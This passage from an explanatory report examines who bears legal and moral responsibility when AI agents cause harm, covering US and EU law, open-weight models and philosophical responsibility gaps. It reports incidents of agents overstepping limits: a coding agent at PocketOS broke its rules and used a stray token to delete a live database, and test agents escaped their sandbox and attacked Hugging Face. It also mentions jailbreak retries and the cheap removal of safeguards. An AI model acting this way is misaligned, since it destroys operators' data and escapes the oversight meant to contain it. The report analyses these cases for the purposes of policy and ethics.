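Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing law can handle these cases. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he objected to talking about AI agents as if they were people, because this helps companies avoid responsibility for what they caused. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he also said that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed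 it doing what they had told it to do.

Other courts have taken a similar approach to chatbots and AI summaries. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot invented a refund policy. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court considered an expression of the company's own business activities. These cases differ from that of the landlord's agent, which did something outside its job, because the chatbot and the search summaries were doing their assigned job of providing information, but doing it badly.

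Whether an agent did "what it was told" depends on how broadly the instruction is described. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) sides with Ferguson and argues that the agents in the recent break-ins did what their makers had asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. On a narrower description, OpenAI told its agents to solve a set of tasks inside a sandbox. In their written reasoning, the agents treated the attack as outside that task, which is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's account of the audit trails. A company can be held responsible without settling this dispute, because giving an agent powerful tools and a broad goal creates a risk whether or not the company ordered the result.

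Ferguson's position also has limits. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable merely because someone could misuse its product, but only if it knows or has reason to know of the customer's illegal purpose. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, and its decision tracked his dissent, according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. So he would hold companies responsible for the instructions they give, the control they have and the promises they make, but would not make them guarantee that their models cause no harm.

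None of this would help the tenant much. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The FTC can order a company to change its practices, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for victims through the courts, and private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

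### How contracts move the loss

The companies behind an agent can also agree among themselves who will bear a loss. Technology contracts often leave most of the risk with the customer. A supplier may sell its software "as is", exclude claims for lost profits, cap its liability at the previous year's fees, and require the customer to cover third-party claims.

An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much can depend on such terms. In late April 2026, the company was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Brinsa, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token that worked on PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to erase the storage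 that contained the live database, and this also destroyed the backups because they were kept too close to it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation.

PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent later listed in writing the ones it had broken. But somebody had also left a token that could delete everything where the agent could reach it. PocketOS could have stored the token elsewhere, the cloud provider could have required a second step before deletion, Cursor could have blocked the agent from using credentials it wasn't given for the task, and Anthropic could have trained the model to follow its rules more reliably.

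Suppose a company in this position loses $400,000 in business, and its contract with the maker of the coding tool has a typical liability cap of twelve months' fees. If it paid $200 a month, it could recover at most $2,400 from that supplier. It may have no contract with the model's developer. Its customers could also demand compensation for lost bookings, because a clause between two companies doesn't bind outsiders. A small deployer may therefore have to pay for nearly everything, even though the larger companies that supplied the tool and the model had more influence over how the agent behaved.

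There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because a supplier charging $200 a month cannot insure every customer's entire business, and the customer knows best how valuable its data are and whether it has backups. A customer that wants more protection can pay for it. This works reasonably well between companies with similar bargaining power, but a small firm can seldom negotiate the terms. Courts set some limits. California, for example, does not let a contract excuse fraud or deliberate injury, but the accident at PocketOS seems to have been neither.

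### Europe's new product rules

The EU is moving some of the risk back to suppliers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries that a defective product causes, and a contract cannot exclude or limit that liability towards the victim. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, so the old rules will govern older products for years. Each member state must write it into national law.

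Suppose the boiler accident happened in Brussels with an agent sold in 2027. The tenant would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider whether the product keeps learning after its sale. She could sue the software firm, and probably also the developer, since the directive covers makers of components that cause the defect.

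The directive also helps her with evidence. She would not have to prove that an engineer was careless. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose what they know, and it can presume a defect if they refuse. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that her claim is probably right, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

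Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover the defect. A developer might use this defence for behaviour that surprised everyone, but it would be hard to argue for agents exceeding their instructions, because companies have documented that many times. Member states can also exclude the defence.

The landlord is not a manufacturer, so the directive does not apply to him. To sue him, the tenant would have to use national law and normally prove that he was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would not have introduced strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission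 announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Victims who sue a deployer or user therefore still depend on the separate fault rules of 27 countries.

### Losses that stay with the victim

Under the product directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use for work at all. This excludes most of what AI agents have damaged so far, which is other companies' systems and data.

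| Loss in the boiler example | US negligence | US strict liability for dangerous activities | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's illness, $200,000 | Yes, if someone was careless | Yes, but a court would probably not apply it here | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Damage to the building, $60,000 | Yes, if someone was careless | Yes, but a court would probably not apply it here | No, because it is business property |
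| Bakery's lost sales, $30,000 | Usually no | Usually no | No |

The bakery's claim is weak everywhere. The usual reason for refusing such claims is that financial losses spread without any obvious limit. If the bakery could sue, so could its flour supplier and the café that buys its bread. That reasoning makes sense when a boiler causes the harm, but an agent that attacks a company's network, as at Hugging Face, may cause only financial loss.

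In Europe, whether a company in that position could recover its losses would depend on where it could sue. The general negligence rule in Germany's civil code protects things such as health and property, but ordinarily not a company's finances. France's equivalent has no such limit, so a French court could order compensation if the company proved fault, harm and a sufficiently direct link between them.

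## Who is responsible for a model that anyone can download?

The landlord's heating agent ran on a model that its developer hosted, so if more tenants had fallen ill, the developer could have corrected the model for every customer or cut off access. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these powers. Users still answer for the crimes they commit with the model, and a company that builds it into a product still has to take reasonable care. But someone who only removes the safeguards will usually have no duties under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, and the original developer may be out of reach in another country.

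### What the developer gives up

The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards, control who gets access and withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these options after an open release, because people can copy the weights and run them on private computers that nobody monitors.

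People who download a model can train their copies to stop refusing harmful requests, just as thieves could with stolen weights, but a developer that has released the weights to everyone has no security duty left to breach. Sometimes people don't need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban its customers much as a developer can. But a banned customer can find another host, or download the weights and run them on rented chips.

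### From the developer to the user

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model. A programmer in Lyon removes its safeguards and uploads the new version to a public repository. A cloud company in Frankfurt offers that version to its customers, and one of them uses it to break into a clinic's computers.

The customer is guilty of hacking. The cloud company may be liable for negligence if it ignored warnings about the account, like the software firm in the hospital case. The repository is harder to hold liable. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) considers a developer the provider of its model even if the developer uploads it to someone else's repository. By the same reasoning, the repository would not be the provider of the programmer's version. EU law can make a website liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves online, but a model probably does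 not count as illegal content merely because it has no safeguards.

A victim could also sue the original developer for negligence. The developer could blame the criminal, as in the hospital case, and also the programmer, but developers know that people remove safeguards. A court would also consider the benefits of publishing the model. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but those disclaimers don't bind the clinic's patients.

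### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from part of its paperwork. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because the weights reveal little about the training data.

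Many models that people call "open" do not qualify under the guidelines. A licence fails if it permits only research or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. Charging for access also disqualifies a model. A licence may, however, include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence is not enough to excuse their developers from the Act's duties. These developers must keep assessing and mitigating risks for as long as the model is in use, which is difficult when they no longer control the copies. The Commission can order a recall, but this could only stop the developer and cooperating websites from distributing the model further.

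Some very capable open-weight models may still keep the exemption. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is 58% of the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Kimi K2.5 scored only slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5, which by a more speculative estimate took about eleven times as much computation to train. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to take the initiative. Newer open-weight models may well be above the threshold.

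The way the Commission counts computation could widen this gap. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The guidelines count the computation used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are publicly accessible, but not the computation used to train the stronger model. A developer can therefore benefit from a large training run without any of its computation counting towards the threshold.

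### Removing the safeguards for $3,000

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties. According to the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

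Suppose the Chinese company's model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold for becoming a provider is 10^25. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one of them at a few thousand dollars. If the programmer in Lyon spends $3,000 on chips that cost $3 an hour, she gets 1,000 hours of computing. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that is about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or one seven-thousandth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold at the same prices would cost her about $21 million.

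If the original model has systemic risk and she cannot find out or estimate how much computation it took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. That is still more than 2,000 times what she used.

The one-third threshold is only an indication, so she could still face a claim that she is a provider. Removing the safeguards from a model that can build cyberweapons arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, and the Commission could try to treat her as a provider on that basis. But the Commission's own FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers only when they exceed one third, so she could fairly complain that she had no warning.

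The guidelines suggest that the original developer should answer for this risk instead. They justify the line partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and removing safeguards is among the most predictable of these. If so, a developer deciding whether to publish a model with systemic risk has to consider how dangerous it would be without its refusals.

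The high computing threshold protects many harmless projects. People adapt open models to legal vocabulary or to small languages, and few of them could afford a frontier developer's compliance department. A lower threshold would burden them and still miss the programmer, because removing safeguards takes so little computing. A rule that covered her would have to be based on what the modification does.

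The AI Act's rules on systems would probably not apply to her either if she turned the model into a free hacking agent. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to certain transparency duties.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer, with no computation threshold. However, the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably covers the programmer if she gives her version away as a hobby. The exclusion would not cover a company that sold access to the same version.

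### California, and developers abroad

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish a transparency report. Once it releases the weights, the developer no longer has to describe how it protects them. It must still report any critical safety incident it discovers later, though it may never learn what someone has done with a private copy.

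The programmer would have no duties under SB 53. Her version of a frontier model is still a frontier model, but the law counts her as a "frontier developer" only if she herself used enough computation to reach its threshold. The original developer may be exempt too. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the computation needed to reach California's threshold.

A law that covers a foreign developer can still be hard to enforce. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. That approach works with a developer that wants European customers, but one with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore both the discussions and a fine. California's Attorney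 General would have a similar problem, and no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce an American judgment.

A victim would then have to sue those who used the model. If the landlord's agent had run on a downloaded Chinese model, the injured tenant could still sue the landlord and the American software firm. The firm might be easier to blame than before, because it chose the model, ran it and could have tested it. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market from its distribution, but a company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission considers that company the model's provider. The company then takes on duties it may be unable to meet, such as documenting a training process it never saw.

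### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

American companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an investigation into this trend (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had used such models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

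The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect a model to be harder to remove than the equipment, because companies can adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. Congress had advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

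The concern about tracing models is convincing, and this verification gap exists whatever country a model comes from. The Huawei comparison is weaker for data, because a company can run downloaded weights on its own servers without sending anything to the developer. As the chairs point out, a model could still have hidden faults that ordinary tests miss.

The chairs also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals can use open models, but the banks were not harmed by a model they had adopted. Barring American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from downloading them.

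### China's draft export controls

China can act before a Chinese developer releases a model, which other governments cannot easily do. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, prohibiting some exports and restricting others. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited technologies include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence.

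China's draft export controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so the controls would not apply to models that anyone can already download. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

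China's commerce ministry says the draft is partly meant to prevent misuse, but its main purpose is to keep valuable technology in the country. An official could approve a model for export because it revealed no national secrets, even if criminals abroad would find it useful. Licensing the export also would not give foreign victims anyone to sue.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, companies have until an open model can do the same to fix those flaws.

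In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one on a general index. Epoch AI used its own index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry covers the model's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

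| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind public closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 2 at release, 3 by December 3, 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General | The best available since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
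| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Given Barry's figure, this may not be a steady trend. That figure is also in some tension with the House chairs' claim that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

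The true gap could be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor service from the companies that host open models may exaggerate it in private tests. Developers also have stronger, unreleased closed models. But the gap could also be smaller, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, as a determined attacker might.

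### Should open release carry duties?

The best argument for duties before release is that nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, shows how serious such a mistake could be. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government also rated the model's hacking abilities the strongest of any open-weight model so far.

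As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A law could require a longer delay, or tests of the model with its safeguards removed. The developer could also give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a closed model with similar abilities. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

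Opponents of such duties can point to the benefits of open models. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models also put pressure on prices. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that cheap models help security teams as well as criminals.

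Duties that only one country imposes could also backfire. If the United States required a six-month delay, Amazon would have to hold back its next open model, while Chinese developers might keep releasing theirs without delay. American companies would then have even more reason to use Chinese models, and criminals could still download them. This objection is strong against long delays in a single country, but much weaker against a few weeks of testing.

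Delaying the release of an open model achieves little if the model is no more dangerous than those people can already download. But releasing the first open model with a new dangerous ability makes that ability permanently available. Duties could apply only to models that add such an ability, though someone would have to test each model against the best open alternatives, and the developer has an interest in finding that its own model adds none.

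## Can anyone be morally to blame for harm that no one intended or foresaw?

People can be to blame for harm they neither intended nor foresaw if they knowingly took an unreasonable risk. If everyone took proper care and an AI agent did harm anyway, probably nobody is to blame, although those who took the risk may still owe the victim an explanation. Some philosophers think AI will make such harms much more common, and they call the result a **responsibility gap**.

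Court rulings do not settle who deserves blame. Ramona Rath, the driver whose brakes failed, was liable for the crash although she had done nothing wrong. The developer of a downloadable model may have acted badly even if it is out of reach of the victim's courts.

### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for what it does, because the manual lets the operator predict and control it. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer answers. Neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning after its sale. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the child's parents only switched it on.

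Matthias doubts that better engineering would solve this. A programmer can read and correct every line of a conventional program, but a neural network's knowledge is spread across a large set of numbers, so people can only test how it behaves. A machine that learns by trial and error must also make some errors to learn. Most of today's models do not change their weights while customers use them, but developers still cannot tell from the weights what an agent will do in a new situation.

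Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but the aircraft chose the target. Putting the machine on trial seems absurd. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible.

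The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack this control and knowledge over its particular acts.
3. The machine itself is not a fit object of blame.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

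### Controlling a risk without controlling the result

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander has enough of it. Himmelreich holds that you control an outcome if it would reliably happen when you gave a certain order and reliably not happen when you didn't. The commander therefore controls whether the aircraft is sent out, and so whether anyone faces the risk, but not whether it bombs this particular group of soldiers, since it might have attacked another target or none.

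Himmelreich compares this to a killer who holds two victims and starts a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but that does not excuse him. The killer wants someone to die, though, and the commander may not, so Himmelreich adds the case of a rescue leader who sends a team to save an injured climber, knowing the mission is dangerous. The climber and one rescuer die. The leader must answer for the decision, but is to blame only if it was reckless or negligent, given the evidence at the time.

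We blame a drunk driver for getting into the car, even though the driver does not choose whom to hit. The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Someone who runs a dangerous AI test without reasonable precautions can deserve blame even without controlling what the agents do next.

Matthias considers a related reply, that manufacturers may know how often their machines go wrong, but thinks this does not help assign responsibility because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That seems mistaken, because people need statistics to judge a risk. Suppose each agent in a test has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, independently of the others. If a lab runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one breaks out is about 86%. The lab could not know which agent would break out, but it could foresee that at least one probably would.

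Defenders of a responsibility gap can fairly reply that blame for taking a risk is different from blame for a death. If two labs run equally reckless tests and only one test kills somebody, the labs seem equally responsible on Himmelreich's view, because they took the same risk. Himmelreich grants that the commander is responsible for the risk but not for the particular bombing, which a victim's family may find hard to accept. Other philosophers think that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves, or that responsibility for a bad decision carries over to its results. If either view is right, the lab whose test killed somebody is also to blame for the death.

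Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible if a weapon is merely unpredictable, as with artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but replies that a machine that really chooses its own targets is different. Sparrow compares blaming its programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. This analogy doesn't fit a lab that runs agents on its own computers, because the lab can watch them and switch them off. It better fits the developer of an open-weight model, who can no longer control the copies. But the developer chose to give up that control, and could have considered what people would do with the model.

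Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, attack the first premise more directly. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people often have limited control over their own behaviour and limited knowledge of why they act. If blame required full control and knowledge, much of ordinary life would have a responsibility gap. A defender could reply that AI makes the problem much worse, and Vallor and Vierkant accept that it can. Still, their point shows that the premise has to mean *reasonable* control and knowledge, which careless labs often have.

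### How much must people foresee?

A company might admit that it controlled the risk but deny that it could have known about it. Himmelreich answers that everyone knows machines sometimes make mistakes, and that armies test new weapons to find out how often. People should also look harder for possible harm when more is at stake.

The sensible standard, as in negligence law, is whether people should have foreseen the general kind of harm and that it was likely enough to require precautions. Foreseeing only that "something might go wrong" is not enough for blame. Every cook knows that food can make people ill, but we do not blame a careful cook whenever it happens. Requiring people to foresee the exact sequence of events would be too strict, because hardly anyone would ever be to blame for an accident.

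*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which discusses agents built for hacking, makes a similar distinction. The case for blaming a tool's makers is weaker if they could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented a harm, though they may still have helped to cause it and had duties connected with it.

On this standard, the second premise is most convincing when a kind of harm first appears, and it gets weaker as experience accumulates. When Matthias wrote in 2004, a machine that invented its own way of misbehaving was mostly a thought experiment. By late 2026, companies had documented many agents that exceeded their instructions or got out of test environments. A developer may still be unable to predict what an agent will do next, but it can no longer say that nobody knew agents might misbehave in these ways.

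Porter, in a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, traces one kind of responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task to a machine. This seems right when their decision shows too little concern for the danger. It is less convincing when they thought carefully and had good reason to expect the machine to do better than a person.

### Could the machine be to blame?

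Sparrow seriously considers punishing a machine. An army could destroy it, or dock its wages if it were paid. But Sparrow thinks real punishment has to make the offender suffer, in such a way that we would feel we had done wrong if the machine turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as troubling as sending a human soldier.

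Sparrow compares the autonomous weapons of the future to child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they do not fully understand the moral significance of what they do. The robots of 2007 had far less independence than a child, but Sparrow expected later ones to have enough to weaken their commanders' responsibility. For the foreseeable future, he thought, they would still not understand enough to bear that responsibility themselves.

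Some philosophers would still give machines part of the responsibility. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and Christian List compares certain AI systems to companies and other groups that we already treat as responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an AI agent might cause serious harm when nobody can find an owner, and recommends ways to hold the agent itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable.

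These proposals do little to refute the third premise. Shutting down an agent or confiscating money it controls may prevent harm or help victims, but neither requires the agent to deserve blame. The comparison with companies also has limits, because a company includes people who can feel ashamed and change how it works. Blaming the machine could also benefit its developer, since public anger would fall on something the developer can replace.

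### Two labs

The argument looks very different for a careless lab than for a careful one. Suppose two labs test how well their agents can hack. An agent escapes from each lab and wipes a hospital's appointment system, and a patient dies after missing urgent treatment.

At the first lab, agents had already reached the internet twice that month. An engineer asked for a pause, but the project's manager refused because a competitor was about to release a new model. The manager is to blame, even though nobody predicted an attack on a hospital, because the manager knew that agents were getting out and could have stopped the test. Anyone else who knew about the escapes and could have stopped the test, but let it go on, is also to blame. The engineer who asked for the pause probably isn't to blame.

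The case would be harder to judge if the manager had paused the test, fixed the known flaws and resumed, as OpenAI did in July 2026 before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Blame would then depend on whether the manager had good reason to think the fixes were enough. California's attorney general alleges that the attack was foreseeable, but even if a court agreed, its ruling would not show which individuals deserved blame.

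The second lab isolated its computers from the internet, checked that the tasks were solvable, paid outsiders to try to break out and watched every run. The agent escaped through a hardware flaw that nobody knew existed. The lab might still be to blame if the test was pointless or if a less capable model would have given the same information. But if the test was the only way to find weaknesses that hospitals urgently needed to fix, the lab took a reasonable risk and was unlucky, and nobody is to blame.

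So the gap argument is right about the second lab, though people may disagree about how much this matters. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that technology doesn't create a gap. If a human is responsible, we can blame that person. If no human is responsible and the machine is not a fit object of blame, it was a mistake to demand that someone be blamed, so there is no gap.

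Defenders can answer that this case differs from an ordinary accident, such as a landslide, because the agent did something that would have been a crime if a person had done it. Even Himmelreich, a critic of the argument, defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a machine did, although a human who did the same thing would be. But Himmelreich notes that this definition also seems to cover animals. If a gentle, well-trained dog suddenly bites a child, perhaps nobody is to blame, and few people think this undermines morality.

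The number of such cases therefore matters. Sparrow accepts that wars include some deaths for which nobody is responsible, but objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths. If escapes from careful labs became typical, they would also become foreseeable. Labs would then have to improve their precautions or stop testing, and those that did neither would be to blame. So the responsibility gap for careful labs should shrink as people learn from accidents, unless agents keep causing entirely new kinds of harm.

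### Anger without a culprit

When people suffer a serious harm, they look for a culprit, and they may want to punish someone even if nobody deserves blame. The philosopher John Danaher called this a **retribution gap** in 2016. If machines cause more of these harms while neither the machines nor their makers deserve punishment, the desire to punish will go unsatisfied more often. Danaher worried that people would then scapegoat the innocent or lose confidence in the law.

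Tigard's objection does not remove the retribution gap, because the gap doesn't depend on whether blame is justified. The patient's family may be furious with the careful lab even after learning that nobody did anything wrong. *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, asks whether people should sometimes overcome their desire for retribution. That may be good advice for the careful lab's victims, but it would not excuse the careless lab, because blame can help to defend shared standards.

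Some evidence suggests that people will not have trouble finding a human to blame. In experiments for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading role. They also judged a developer that had ignored its safety evaluations for profit much like one that had not done any. Both developers were careless, so the comparison does not show how people would judge a careful one, but it suggests that public anger may not vary much with the kind of conduct.

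Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. If two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor who has to choose between them may feel guilty for years, and letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden. This argument is about choices in which every option is terrible, so it does not apply to an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, where nobody faced such a choice.

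### Which gaps remain?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. The first is a gap in blame, and the objections to Matthias and Sparrow mainly affect that one.

| Gap | What is missing | What remains after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A gap only if everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part in what happened | A partial gap, because a lab can explain why it ran a test but often not why the agent acted as it did |
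| Public accountability | An explanation from officials to the public | A gap whenever an agency relies on a system it cannot explain |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to fulfil it | A gap that organisations can close in advance |

The active responsibility gap probably matters more for preventing harm than the culpability gap, which attracts the most attention. For example, OpenAI let its test continue after an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not anyone deserves blame for this, a company can decide beforehand which warnings must stop a test and who has the authority to stop it.

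The public accountability gap also has little to do with control. Suppose a city's AI system wrongly denies a family housing benefit. The official who bought the system may be easy to identify, but the family still has no proper explanation if that official cannot say why the system rejected them.

### Many hands

In a large organisation, it can also be hard to find a culprit because so many people contributed to the harm. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the **problem of many hands** in a 1980 article about public officials. Suppose 40 people at the careless lab each had a small part in the patient's death, so each can blame the other 39. One approved the budget, another wrote the network settings, and a third noticed a strange message and assumed that a colleague would deal with it.

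This problem is older than AI and does not depend on machines being unpredictable. Some of the 40 may well have done something wrong, but an outsider cannot easily tell who, or how seriously. AI agents can make the problem worse. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across their owners, users and designers until no single person can reasonably claim it.

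*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* discusses a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi to hold everyone who was causally relevant to a bad outcome fully morally responsible by default, whatever they intended. People could rebut this presumption. The proposal would stop employees from avoiding responsibility by blaming one another, but it seems too broad as a theory of blame, because someone who did a routine job well would start out as responsible as the manager who ignored the warnings.

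Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among them. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives the example of two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. Each is fully responsible, though not solely responsible, because another person's wrongdoing doesn't excuse one's own. Similarly, an employee who ignored a clear danger is no less to blame because ten colleagues ignored it too. Where people made only tiny mistakes, it may be more accurate to blame the company, since the fault may lie in how it organised their work.

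### Blaming the nearest person

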